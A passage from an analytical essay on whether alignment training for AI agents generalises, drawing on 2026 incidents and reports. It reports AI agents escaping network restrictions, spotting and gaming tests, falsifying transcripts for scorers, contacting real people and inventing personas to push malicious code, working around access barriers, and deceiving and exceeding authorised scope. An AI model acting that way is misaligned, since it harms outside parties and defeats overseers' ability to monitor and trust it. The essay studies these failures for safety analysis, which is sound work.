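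After the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also plans to widen training coverage of interactions among agents and of actions that could harm outsiders. On 20 September, though, an agent in a training run found another gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July the equivalent delay was 11 days. Detection had improved, but a new model had still done something very similar.

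The stepwise reply is therefore right that capable systems can show warning signs before they do serious damage. But in the last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, a system escapes control, and its developers wouldn't have time to train a better successor. Earlier incidents can help only if the training done in response also works in that case.

### Simulated opportunities and test recognition

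Developers can build scenarios that look like real chances to break the rules and train a system to leave them alone. How much this helps depends on whether the system can tell the difference. Take the best possible detector, using only what the system can observe, and let D be the share of real opportunities that it labels real minus the share of simulated ones that it labels real. Then

chance of misbehaving in a real opportunity ≤ chance of misbehaving in a simulated one + D

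A system can't treat two situations differently unless something it observes differs between them. If the best detector labels 60% of real opportunities and 50% of simulated ones as real, D is the difference, 0.1, and the simulation gives useful information about behaviour in the real case. If the detector never makes a mistake, D is 1, and good behaviour in the simulation guarantees nothing about the real case.

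Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 30% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would see a failure rate of 0.3%. Further training on the same tests could lower that figure either by improving the model's behaviour or by making it better at spotting tests.

Models could already recognise tests to some extent in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple human baseline. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that their training cut the rate at which o3 secretly broke rules or withheld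 information from 13% to 0.4%, in tests unlike those used for training. However, models often reasoned that someone was testing them, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced secret misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to situations that models take to be real.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident went further and tried to interfere with their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had reached the answer, though OpenAI apparently hadn't included such a check. The agents researched ways to alter the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI found little evidence that models had tried to fool human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors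 saw. The agents were also wrong about how the test worked, which suggests that they were far from perfect at reasoning about tests.

A system can make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as an exercise. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and calls its findings on this mixed.

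Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%). The comparison is less reliable than it appears because the runs weren't independent: later agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI's explanation partly resembles OpenAI's. The agents were persistent, and in some runs a badly configured prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so impossible tasks can't be the whole cause. Nobody had told the agents not to contact real people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI studied the models' behaviour, not their training,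 so we don't know whether training had rewarded similar actions or had never included a challenge like this where agents could contact real people.

AISI decided with earlier generations of models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. More capable models could take a much wider range of actions with the same access. Developers who train models in simulations of the internet face a similar problem, because they have to anticipate what a more capable model might try to do there.

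### Whether good behaviour carries over

A system can behave well in situations that its training didn't include. Similarly, a person who has learned not to steal from shops usually won't steal from an unlocked house. In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects, and good behaviour might spread in the same way.

The best recent evidence for this comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after changing its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of tests, some of them unlike anything in Astra's training. OpenAI built the first two tests below after it had finished training Astra:

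| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

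The planted shortcut test is the most relevant to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI chose the hardest tasks from the same set and gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to match this test. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, and that training seems to have carried over to this one. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have behaved on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol.

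These large improvements span quite different situations, which is hard to explain if training had fixed only the failures OpenAI had seen. But the tests are OpenAI's own, and the company lists the model's awareness of tests as a limitation. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to avoid detection. A rate of zero is less reassuring if the model has also become harder to monitor, although OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions overall.

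AISI then got the opposite ranking of the two models on a different test. It reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack targets software or services that the real target relies on. According to Mint, those earlier models were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and the tests attacked no real systems.

Both sets of results could be correct. The rate of completed attacks combines willingness and skill:

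rate of completed attacks = chance of trying × chance of success after trying

Suppose both models tried to carry out an attack in 30% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 90%. Sol would then complete an attack in 6% of runs and Astra in 27%, because Astra would be more capable, even though both were equally willing. But Astra may also have been more willing. To find out, we would need to know how often each model started an attack, including the attempts that failed.

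Even if greater skill explains the result, it would still be a concern, because a tendency that earlier models already had would now lead to completed attacks. This is how capability brings new situations within reach. OpenAI's training had reduced attacks on the planted shortcuts to zero in its own test, but the model didn't reliably show the same restraint in AISI's simulation. The results don't show whether training had never covered that kind of opportunity or had rewarded something similar in tasks where nobody noticed the cheating.

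OpenAI found a further reversal in its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. In internal tests, the model deceived more than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI shelved the release in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

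In this case there is some reason to suspect that training rewarded persistence. The model had become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before finishing a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still planned to investigate what caused the regression. If training rewards a model for continuing when a tool is missing or a first attempt fails, the model may also work around restrictions, which look much like any other obstacle. This explanation fits the findings from the Hugging Face incident, but it is only a guess until OpenAI finishes its investigation.

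The shelving also supports gradual development, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. But it suggests that restraint, once learned, may not last. Successive versions of a model share much of their training, and a change that makes one version more persistent can weaken behaviour that earlier training had improved.

Byrnes discusses the wider disagreement in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Optimists see the decent behaviour of language models as a reason to expect that developers can solve alignment. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, since he expects the most dangerous systems to be of a different kind. The results from 2026 leave the dispute unsettled, because restraint carried over to many new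 situations, which is more than the strongest version of the pessimists' view would predict, but failed in some that matter a great deal.

### What repairing known failures shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated all ten failures it had given them as targets. If AI systems can do this reliably, they could greatly shorten the time between finding a problem and correcting it, which would help developers keep up with rapid growth in capability.

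Ten successes are still a small sample. If the targets were a random selection from some larger group of failures, the researchers could be unable to fix up to about 26% of that group and still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all ten:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The selection is also unlikely to be random, because people choose targets they have already noticed and know how to measure. Noticing a failure can be harder than testing for it, as the two months before the Hugging Face attack show. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it had a test for a closely related failure within weeks, and its next model passed.

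There is a standard way to estimate how much remains undiscovered, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If testers have recorded N failures and sorted them into kinds,

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / N

Suppose testers record 200 failures, and 12 of them are of kinds that appear only once. The next failure has about a 6% chance of being a new kind. If developers completely fix every kind they have seen, without causing others, about 6% of the original failures remain. A system that failed 0.1% of the time would then fail 0.006% of the time. Even if the remaining failures became 50 times as frequent in use, the rate would be only 0.3%. Finding and fixing ordinary failures one kind at a time works well.

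The estimate holds only while new situations come from the same mix as the old ones. If a more capable model can do something that no earlier model could, the record of past failures contains no examples of what it might do with that ability, however thoroughly developers have fixed those failures. Automated researchers could help by searching for new failures in simulations, and they might think of situations that people would miss. But the model may recognise the simulations as tests, and the researchers couldn't safely give it a real opportunity to escape control to see what it does.
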